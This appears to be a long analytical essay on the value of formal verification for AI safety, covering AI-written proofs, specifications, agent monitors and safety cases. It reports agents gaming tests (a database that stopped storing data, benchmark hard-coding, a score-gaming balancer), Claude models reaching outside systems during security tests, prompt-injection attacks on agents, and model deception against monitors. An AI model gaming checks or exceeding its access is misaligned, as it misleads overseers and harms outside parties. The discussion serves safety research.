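Another Anthropic project gives a rough idea of the cost. In 11 days, a general-purpose Claude model wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using about six billion output tokens, the units in which a model produces text. At the same rate, 180 million lines would take about 83 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $2 million, or $17,000 per library. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower, since proofs about machine code may be more repetitive than mathematics. Even at ten times the estimate, each library would cost only about as much as one specialist's pay for a year. The correctness proof for seL4 took 20.5 person-years, although the seL4 team proved a much stronger property.

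### What a no-crash proof leaves open

A library for checking digital signatures could be proved never to crash and still accept every forged signature. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls faults like this logic bugs, meaning behaviour that breaks a program's unwritten rules. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so theorems made from fuzz tests tend to miss them too.

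Other gaps come from the model of the computer. OpenNET lists threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and abnormal hardware behaviour as risks the proofs don't cover. The RISC-V proof also doesn't cover the version for x86 processors, which most servers use, because a compiler produces different instructions for them. Fixing a bug in the source code still helps every version. The x86 gap may soon close. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published proof to cover a complete x86 Linux program of this kind.

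| Fault | Does the no-crash theorem exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Missing bounds check in code that the fuzz test runs | Yes |
| The same fault in a function that no fuzz test calls | No |
| Two threads changing the same data at once | No |
| Forged signature accepted as genuine | No |
| Error that the compiler makes only for x86 | No |

Stronger theorems are possible if people write stronger specifications. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proof about the messaging service Signal. The proof covers properties such as authentication and forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. Unlike the no-crash theorems, this proof concerns the software's purpose. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision.

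### Checking proofs that an AI wrote

In August 2026 Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a postmortem of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, meaning a bug that let it accept a proof of something false. Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had relied on an optional feature, but this bug was in the part of Lean that every user has to trust. The bug does not affect the 123 libraries, because their proofs are in Rocq. The Signal proofs do depend on Lean's kernel, so another bug of this kind could undermine them.

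AI makes bugs that let a proof checker accept a false proof more dangerous, because a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit one without anybody intending it to. Lean's developers advise repeated checks in high-risk cases and host a public collection of independent proof-checking kernels for this purpose. A false proof would have to get past every kernel the user tried.

Even a perfect kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to test AI-written proofs, starting with whether the formal statement matches the claim made in words. He gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not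 state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles. When he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The library proofs are about 14 times as long in total, but a company that uses one library only has to check the proofs about that library.

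For software, the statement being proved includes the model of the processor and everything the specification mentions. In the Signal work, that is about 26,000 lines. At an illustrative 200 lines an hour, one careful reader would need 130 hours, which is feasible for a program that so many people rely on, but few libraries will get that much attention. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a toolkit for building AI agents and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but such a run doesn't establish that the rest of the code is correct.

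### Would proofs have excluded the PHP flaws?

On 21 October 2026, the day before Anthropic published the library study, the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP, and that researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Secure software is supposed to prevent this kind of emergency.

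A no-crash proof rules out a flaw only if the flaw causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, is in code that a fuzz test runs, and doesn't depend on anything outside the model. The flaw's severity makes no difference. For example, attackers could use either of two older PHP flaws to run their own code on a server. In CVE-2019-11043, a specially written web address made PHP write just before the start of a buffer, a memory error that a proof would have exposed if a fuzz test ran the code for handling web addresses. In CVE-2024-4577, Windows converted an unusual hyphen in a web address into an ordinary one, and PHP then treated the text after it as command-line options. Every memory access was valid, so the no-crash theorem would have been true even though the server was open to attack.

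Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of critical PHP flaws are memory errors, that fuzz tests run the relevant code for half of those, and that the model covers four-fifths of that half. No-crash proofs would then have a 24 per cent chance of excluding each of the two flaws, and about a 6 per cent chance of excluding both if the chances were independent. An attacker needs only one flaw, so most websites would probably still have needed the emergency update. A funder should not count the PHP emergency as one that these proofs would have prevented.

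To exclude the 2024 flaw, a proof would have needed a specification requiring that text from a web address never become a command-line option. That requirement is easy to write once the attack is known. An engineer who thought of it beforehand could have fixed the program without a proof, though a proof would have caught any case the engineer missed.

### Whether secure software counts as AI safety

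Even much better security might do little about the dangers that concern AI safety funders. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is among the critiques that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* takes most seriously. He does not consider secure software to be really an AI safety agenda, and there is a good case for his view. Secure software would be valuable even if AI posed no special danger, and it does not change how an AI behaves when it has permission to act.

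One reply is that security protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's monitoring or safeguards. Another is that security limits what a rogue system can do, because an AI that spreads by breaking into other computers needs vulnerable ones. The essay addresses this danger when it describes guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain systems that might copy themselves out and replicate like malware.

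The essay adds that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, while verified software could let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". In the library study, however, Claude's attempts at proof also turned up hundreds of bugs, and an attacker could run the same process and keep the bugs secret. Defenders gain an advantage only after users have installed the fixed versions.

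The benefit of security also depends on how attackers get in. A thief who wants model weights can bribe an employee or trick one into revealing a password. ARIA attributed 30 to 40 per cent of cyber losses to attacks on code. If 35 per cent of attempts to steal weights relied on such attacks, and proofs excluded 24 per cent of the flaws involved, they would stop about 8 per cent of attempts, before allowing for thieves who then try another way. Both percentages are guesses when applied to weight theft, but on these figures no-crash proofs alone would bring a modest benefit.

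The disagreement is mostly about r, the weight a funder gives to a kind of benefit, and r should depend on the software. A foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes could reasonably set r at 1 for systems that store model weights or contain agents, and at 0.1 for a library that reads image files. Hatfield-Dodds is right about most of the 123 libraries. Anthropic and Theorem drew them from a collection of fuzz-tested projects, which makes sense for showing that the method works but not for reducing the danger from AI.

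### Who deserves the credit

A general-purpose model did the proving, so a funder has to ask what provable safety research contributed. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that a specialist at Galois, the company that created Ivory for HACMS, was very surprised that a general coding agent could complete complex proof steps. The agent still needed an expert to act as its project manager.

People also supplied much of what the model needed. In Anthropic's Fermat project, the agents failed at first because they lost track of their work, and succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which a Columbia University group had designed for organising large proofs. The library study relied on Rocq, existing fuzz tests and people with long experience of verification. Nickolai Zeldovich, who co-wrote the study, had worked on a verified file system called FSCQ in 2015, as had Tej Chajed, who is now on Google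 DeepMind's Signal team. Most of the credit for this human contribution therefore belongs to formal methods as a whole, and little to provable safety research.

The Signal proof is a useful test of the counterfactual share. In August 2026, Gavran's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* cited the Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot project as an example of efforts to verify major applications end to end. Less than three months later, Google DeepMind published its own proof about Signal's code. The two projects may cover different parts of the software, but a donor who had paid for a Signal proof believing that nobody else would produce one would have been wrong.

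Google DeepMind was one of four groups that announced proofs about machine code between 22 October and 28 November 2026. The others were Anthropic with Theorem, Zellic with V12, and the developers of Verified Garbage, an experimental cryptography library that AI models wrote and verified in Lean for six processor families. When several groups reach the same point within six weeks, a grant to one more group will rarely make the result arrive much sooner.

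Suppose a grant delivers a verified component six months before somebody else would, and the component stays useful for ten years. Then c is 0.05. If q is 0.9, because such proofs now usually succeed, b is 100 and r is 0.3, secure software contributes 1.35 units, compared with 12 in the original example. AI has made the spillover much more likely, but it has also removed most of the reason to fund it.

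Some of the remaining work has a larger c. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives funders two options. The riskier one is to advance AI until it can verify projects of more than a million lines, a goal AI companies are already working towards. The safer one is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with definite plans for getting the results adopted. AI has sped up adoption least. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Paying maintainers to review fixes and ship verified versions would probably improve security more than paying for further proofs, although little of the money would go to provable safety research.

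## Formal specifications that are useful without proofs

AI can now write proofs with little effort, but somebody still has to decide what the proofs should establish. A formal specification states that decision exactly, which is useful even if nobody proves anything. Engineers can check it for contradictions, generate tests from it and use it to monitor a running system. Lawyers, managers and programmers can also argue about its exact wording, which is hard to do with an English rule that each of them reads differently.

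### An English rule made exact

Suppose a company tells an AI agent never to send customer data outside the company. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to read a record, send an email or share a file. A programmer trying to write an exact version of the instruction might first require that any email containing customer data go to a company address. To refine this rule, the programmer has to settle several questions that the English instruction left open.

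| Word in the rule | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Send | Does sharing a folder with an outsider count? | Yes, and so does any call that lets an outsider read the data |
| Customer data | Does a sales total count? | Only if it covers fewer than 20 customers |
| Outside | Is a contractor with a company email address outside? | Yes, unless the staff list includes them |
| Never | Can a manager approve an exception? | Yes, for one item of data and one recipient |

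The company also wants the agent to email customers their invoices. Customers are outside the company, so the two rules conflict over every invoice. An employee would probably resolve the conflict without noticing it. A solver that has both rules in formal notation can find an action that one requires and the other forbids, and the company then has to choose. Here it decides that customers may receive their own data. The rule becomes:

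exposes(d, r) → staff(r) ∨ owner(d) = r ∨ approved(d, r)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the agent may let recipient r read data d only if r is on the staff list, d is r's own data, or a manager has already approved showing d to r. A privacy lawyer might object that this lets any employee see any customer's data. The English rule allowed that too, but the flaw is easier to notice in the formula.

### From the condition to a test and a monitor

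In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and software generates inputs that might break it. Here each input is a sequence of tool calls, and the program under test is a guard that allows or refuses each call. If the agent can make 18 different calls, there are 5,832 possible sequences of three, and a computer can easily try them all. One of them is:

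1. Read a customer's invoice.
2. Save it in an empty folder.
3. Share the folder with a supplier.

The guard should refuse the third call, because the supplier is not on the staff list, does not own the invoice and has no approval. A guard that checks only emails would allow the call and fail the test. The programmer did not have to anticipate this leak, because the software generated the sequence and the condition supplied the correct answer.

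A monitor can apply the same condition while the agent works. It tracks the customer data the agent has read, the files that contain it and the approvals managers have given, and blocks any call that would make the condition false. It is hard to determine whether a message contains customer data. A search for copied text would miss a paraphrase such as "our biggest client in Leeds is three months behind". The monitor could instead treat everything the agent writes after reading a record as containing that record, but then it would block many harmless messages.

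### How often such monitors are right

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five formal rules to recordings of agents at work. Each rule required prior approval for one type of risky action, and one covered sending, sharing and uploading data. Many of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Among runs by GPT-4o, an older model, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. In just over half of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful tool call.

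Those rates are too poor for automatic blocking. If, for illustration, 10 in every 10,000 runs contained a successful attack, the monitor would catch seven of them and raise about 2,900 false alarms. It did worst on harmless banking tasks, flagging 79.2 per cent of them, because ordinary banking also involves moving money.

The logs are mostly to blame because they contained no approvals. Each rule therefore amounted to an alarm for a type of action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. A company that records approvals should get fewer false alarms, though this experiment can't show how many fewer. Trying to apply the rules did show what the logs lacked, and the team proposes 12 fields that future logs should include.

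Other groups are building monitors that can intervene. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls while the model is still generating them, so it can catch a breach before the call runs. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor that checks an agent's whole run, so its rules can cover data passing from one call to another. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's entire plan before the agent carries out any of it.

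### Finding out what the user meant

A programmer wrote the customer data rule by hand, but AI can help write such rules. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the title phrase to mean automatically turning what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. The simplest are individual tests. Stronger ones are conditions that a program checks as it runs, and stronger still are contracts that a proof tool can check for every input.

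Even a short request can need a specification to make its meaning clear. A program asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a small study published in 2024, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 per cent of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it. The tasks were short benchmark problems, so the gain may be smaller on large programs.

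Lahiri also describes a way to test the specification itself, by checking that it accepts correct outputs and rejects deliberately altered ones. This automated check found a gap in an AI-written specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result would always pass, even when the lists share elements. The check needs examples of correct outputs, though, and only the user can say whether those are right.

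AI-written specifications can also find real bugs without any proof. In another 2024 study, language models wrote conditions on what functions should return, and these caught one in eight of the hundreds of bugs collected from large Java projects. Newer models would probably do better.

### Bugs found by formalising existing code

Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who leads the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, an agent toolkit. It used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. The work produced 16 sets of fixes, some of them for race conditions, which are errors that appear only when operations happen in an unexpected order. Formalising code can expose such errors because whoever does it has to state which orders are possible. *Lean Squad* (Syme,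 2026) describes a similar project in which AI agents formalised parts of three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

These results don't show how many of the bugs the same models would have found just by reading the code. In December 2026 Anthropic reported on four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, danluu had agents write a program for the Zstd compression format under 26 different instructions. Some were to use property-based testing, TLA+ or Lean, and one added nothing to the basic task. No technique clearly outperformed the rest, and agents given only the basic task did well above average.

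The agents chose poor properties. They mostly proved things that did not matter when told to use formal methods, and often generated random inputs that the program was right to reject when told to use property-based testing. One kind of test gave four identical streams of data to a feature that handles four streams, so it could not detect a mix-up between them. Funding work that helps people choose good properties will therefore probably achieve more than funding work that makes the tools easier to run.

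A formal model may also describe a different program from the one in use. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark whose developers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original paper on the method, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code. Engineers therefore need to reproduce each suspected bug in the program. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a package that implements Cherny's method, has the agent trace every counterexample to particular lines of code. Once a formal model matches the program, engineers can keep it and compare its outputs with the program's after every change.

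### The database that stored nothing

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that sped up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names, by a factor of six. The agent's program passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the pattern's starting number and recalculated each value on request. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users put in it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that few people would think to ("certainly we didn't!").

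Krentsel and colleagues identify two faults, which they call the requirement gap (the written requirements left out something people wanted) and the model gap (the test data was more predictable than real data). A proof that the program met its written requirements would close neither gap.

The missing one-line requirement is that after a user saves value v under name k, reading k returns v until somebody changes it. A property-based test could check this by saving random 64-bit values and reading them back. A program that did not store them would have about one chance in 18 quintillion of returning the right value each time. A monitor could make the same comparison while the program is in use. A team that routinely specified what each basic operation does would probably have written this requirement beforehand, though it is easier to write now that everyone knows what went wrong.

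A verified program can also fail to serve its purpose. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a formally verified database engine built by AI agents. In one mode, the agents had hard-coded a standard benchmark's row numbering, such as customer k always being in row k − 1. The code checks that this numbering holds, so the answers can still be correct. But people run the benchmark to learn how fast an engine would be on their own data, and the specification did not cover that.

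### Harm, manipulation and other hard words

People tend to specify what they can easily measure. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that had to balance work among the specialised parts of an AI model, called experts. The program improved its score by giving some experts no work, because the score did not require it to use every expert. The customer data rule has a similar weakness. It covers records and recipients, which a computer can list, but not an agent that uses the data to pressure a customer.

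To forbid manipulation, the company would need to define it. It could ban false statements meant to change a decision, but the agent could still frighten a customer with carefully chosen true ones. The ban would also stop the agent from bluffing in a card game that the customer had asked to play. Adding exceptions would help only with known cases. Kekatos and colleagues say their method does not cover rules about the meaning of free text. The company could have a second AI judge whether a message is manipulative, but the formal rule would then depend on that AI's inexact judgments, and the AI would become part of the trusted base.

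Dalrymple's example specification has the same problem with the word "harm". The probability limit of 10⁻⁴ is exact, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, which is much harder for a chatbot than for a power grid.

According to Krentsel and colleagues, people often find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule behind it. They also change their minds, for instance when they see an agent make a large refund and only then decide that such refunds need human approval. A program trained to predict their judgements might match every past one and still be wrong about a new case. Complete specifications are possible for small closed problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, if the only requirement is the right sum.

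### Whether people can audit the requirements

Advocates of formal specification can still reply that people can at least audit a written requirement. A lawyer can read the customer data rule, whereas nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether it would show an invoice to a supplier. After an incident, investigators can establish whether the agent broke the rule or the rule was wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that people approve a written contract for software that AI agents build, after a checking phase reports ambiguities and contradictions in the specification. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, would also require any AI that turns instructions into rules to list the assumptions it added.

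The reply is right, but auditors find a wrong requirement more easily than a missing one. The team with the faulty database would probably have approved its own requirements. More AI reviewers may not help, because reviewers working from the same incomplete document can overlook the same omission. The TiCoder study suggests a better kind of audit, in which people judge concrete cases instead of formulas. An auditor who saw the three calls that exposed the invoice could say that the last one should fail without knowing any logic.

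In the illustrative grant, specifications had a q of 0.5, a c of 0.5 and a b of 20, contributing 5 units. A grant for another general-purpose agent monitor might now have a q of 0.9 but a c of only 0.1, because several groups are already building them, and would contribute 1.8 units. Little of the credit would belong to provable safety research, since Kekatos and colleagues used an existing monitor without changing it. Fewer people seem to be producing realistic recordings of agents that include approvals and times, or collecting expert judgements on difficult cases. If that work had a q of 0.6 and a c of 0.5, with the same b, it would contribute 6 units, and developers of every monitor could use the results.

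## Proofs within safety cases and alongside other safeguards

To decide whether to deploy an AI system, a company has to combine a few proofs, many test results and much expert judgement. In most safety cases, a proof supports one of several claims that must all be true, but it can also support one of several safeguards, any of which would be enough to prevent harm. A proof that barely improves a safety case can make a set of safeguards a hundred times more reliable, provided the safeguards don't fail together.

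### A safety case as a tree

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Take the AI agent that fixes a company's billing software. A monitor checks every request the agent makes, using fixed access rules and a second AI that judges whether a request looks harmful. The company's safety case might look like this, with an illustrative chance that each of the lowest claims is false:

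- The agent cannot seriously harm the company or its customers.
  - The company can tell which requests to stop.
    - The rules forbid every harmful action that a rule can describe (0.20).
    - The AI judge recognises all other harmful requests (0.10).
  - The software stops those requests.
    - The sandbox has no way out except through the monitor (0.05).
    - The access-rule engine refuses every request the rules forbid (0.05).
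    - The monitor blocks every request the judge flags (0.02).

Engineers could prove the three claims about software, given a model of the machine. They can't prove the two about harmful requests, because what counts as harmful depends on the company's customers, its business and the law. If the five claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.64

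so there is about a 36 per cent chance that at least one is false. This is the chance that the argument fails. The chance of actual harm is lower, because the agent may never exploit the gap.

A proof that lowers the sandbox claim's 0.05 to 0.001 brings the total down to about 33 per cent. Proving all three software claims to that standard brings it to 28 per cent. More proofs about the software can't take it any lower, because 28 per cent is the chance that at least one of the two claims about harmful requests is false. The company could also reach about 28 per cent without any proofs by halving the 0.20 chance that its rules are incomplete.

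If the failures are not independent, the total could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if the smaller failures happen only alongside the largest, to 42 per cent, if no two failures coincide. When every claim has to be true, more overlap between failures means a lower total.

Some proofs fit into such a tree more easily than others. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes proofs that settle whether a statement is true, proofs that bound a probability, and proofs that an estimate will approach the right answer if a computation runs for long enough. A bound on a probability can go straight into the calculation. A proof of eventual convergence is harder to use, because the company has to decide at a particular moment without knowing how close the estimate is by then.

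### An isolation claim that was false

A 0.001 chance of failure is optimistic for a sandbox, even one with a perfect proof. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases.

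A verified kernel would not have helped, because it would have enforced the faulty configuration. A useful proof would show that no route leads from the test machine to an outside address. This is a finite question about firewall rules and routing tables, so a solver can answer it, but somebody has to run the solver on the configuration in use. If one installation in 50 is misconfigured, the sandbox claim fails at least 2 per cent of the time, and proving it lowers the company's total only from 36 per cent to 34.

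Anthropic's search for incidents was also incomplete. It first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set from tests that also had internet access, so Anthropic found the fourth case only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

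### What published safety cases rest on

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To make the agent honest, the company trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, and the training rewards the winner. The safety case rests on four claims:

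1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest after deployment.
4. The place where the company uses it can tolerate some errors.

Mathematics can support the second claim. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that some forms of debate have an equilibrium favouring the truth, even when one debater is much stronger. The result depends on idealised assumptions, and it is unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater could present a long false argument whose flaw its opponent lacks the computing power to find. The theorem also can't show that training will reach the equilibrium, so the first claim needs experiments. The sketch deals mainly with low-stakes settings, where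 a few bad actions cannot cause extreme harm by themselves.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists other work from the institute, including a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks, which requires testing. Another sketch covers AI control, the use of safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to defeat them. Proofs are most useful there, because claims about containment can be claims about ordinary software.

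*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also criticises AI safety cases for justifying a system after its developers have built it. Safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them. The timing matters for proofs. Amazon, for example, could verify its isolation engine only after redesigning its hypervisor to separate isolation from everything else. A company that begins its safety case after settling the design will find few claims it can feasibly prove.

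### Anthropic's argument and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a real argument of this kind that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Another is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to exist undetected. A third is that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient.

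Part of the argument depends on four claims all being true: a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then act in time. A proof could support the second claim by showing that no tool call can bypass the monitor. It couldn't show that the monitor would recognise sabotage, or that staff would respond quickly enough.

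Anthropic instead supports its claim about undetected misalignment with several lines of evidence meant to reinforce one another, including its experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Several of these depend on the models being unable to hide their behaviour. If the models can hide it, the clean record of earlier models and the clean test results both lose much of their value. The claim that models cannot hide their behaviour is therefore much more important than its place as one of eight suggests, and no existing proof method can establish it.

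Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

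The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. METR had far more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe, this time from AI systems speeding up AI research, was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

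A safety argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. Proofs about containment last longer, because a theorem about a sandbox covers every program that runs inside it, however capable. Suppose a model has the skill to carry out a harmful plan 5 per cent of the time, and containment independently fails 10 per cent of the time. Both safeguards then fail together 0.5 per cent of the time. If the next model has the skill half the time, that figure rises to 5 per cent. With verified containment that fails 2 per cent of the time, it would rise to only 1 per cent.

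Companies also rarely make claims precise enough to prove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish new evidence instead of auditing structured safety cases, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Proofs about containment suit that aim unusually well. A company can publish the specification and proof of its sandbox, and a competitor can recheck both without relying on the company's judgement. The competitor would still have to trust that the company runs the version it verified. Nobody yet knows how to write a theorem for the question Cotra cares about most, which is whether an AI would try to undermine human control.

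### When one working safeguard is enough

Correlation has the opposite effect when any one safeguard can prevent the harm. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time fail together 1 per cent of the time. In general, if each fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent, so the second safeguard removes slightly less than half the risk. A safeguard that fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, would be a better addition, because the chance that both fail would be 3 per cent. Even an independent safeguard that fails half the time would lower that chance to 5 per cent.

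Proofs can be much more valuable in this arrangement. If the second safeguard is independent and a proof lowers its failure rate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that both fail drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. In the billing agent's safety case, a proof of similar strength reduced the chance of failure by only about a tenth.

A shared assumption can remove most of this benefit. Suppose two safeguards both fail whenever one assumption is wrong, which has a 5 per cent chance. When the assumption holds, each fails independently about 5.3 per cent of the time. Overall, each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time, and both fail together 5.3 per cent of the time. If engineers prove the second safeguard correct, so that it fails only when the assumption is wrong, the chance that both fail falls only to 5 per cent. If the proof instead depended on a different assumption, one that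 was unrelated to the first safeguard and also had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, both would fail only 0.5 per cent of the time.

The security tests that reached the internet are an example of safeguards failing together. The models ran without the protections against cyber misuse that Anthropic builds into its released models. This is standard in such tests, and reasonable if the test is isolated. But when the isolation failed, the protections that might have limited the damage were already off.

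### Seven techniques with overlapping weaknesses

Dung and Mai examine the same problem in methods for aligning AI. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, all ten will fail once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. To see which case is closer to the truth, they consider which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques fail.

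Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI that follows written principles, or from a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong training). The fourth is debate, and the fifth is iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, which then learn from the combined results. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and alter it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

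| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way | All except Scientist AI |
| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | All except debate and Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | All except iterated amplification and representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate and iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
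| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | The same four |
| Developers refuse to accept the cost or the loss of performance | Iterated amplification and Scientist AI; unclear for debate |

The three feedback methods are the easiest to add to companies' current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three gives a company less protection than three independent methods would. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering because the two have mostly different weaknesses, though both could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its training.

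Dung and Mai's table records their own judgement, and they call their analysis exploratory. Nobody can work out a correlation from the table, because it contains no probabilities and two techniques might share a weakness that almost never matters. Dung and Mai cover only methods that make the model itself safer, not monitoring, safety evaluations or governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently. They don't assess formal proof either, but they warn in a footnote that a mathematical guarantee can still fail, because its definition of safety may be too narrow or the safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use it.

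A verified sandbox does well against most of their seven conditions. Its theorem covers every program, so it holds whether the model is pretending to be aligned, has generalised badly or has picked up bad habits from a narrow task. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. The other three conditions remain a serious concern. A more capable agent is more likely to find a leak that the proof's model omits, such as the timing of memory reads, and two colluding agents could use the same leak to communicate. Companies may also refuse to use a sandbox that is slower or lacks features.

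The best argument for including proofs in a portfolio of safeguards is that they fail for different reasons than most alignment work. Most alignment work tries to change or understand the model, and could fail because the model is deceptive or has changed in a way nobody expected. The guarantee from a sandbox proof fails mainly because of faulty hardware, a wrong configuration or an incomplete specification.

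### Shared errors about the world

Proofs and other safeguards can still fail together because the same people design them from the same list of threats. If Anthropic's list omits an important threat, its tests, monitors and any proofs it commissions will probably all miss it. A critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which took a rover to Mars. The guarantee covered only whether the lander's onboard software would run as designed, not whether the craft would land safely.

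The essay replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the real world that could be wrong, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes its assumptions explicit. That is an advantage when a company uses several safeguards, because staff can list the assumptions behind each one and look for overlap. It doesn't help with assumptions that nobody has noticed.

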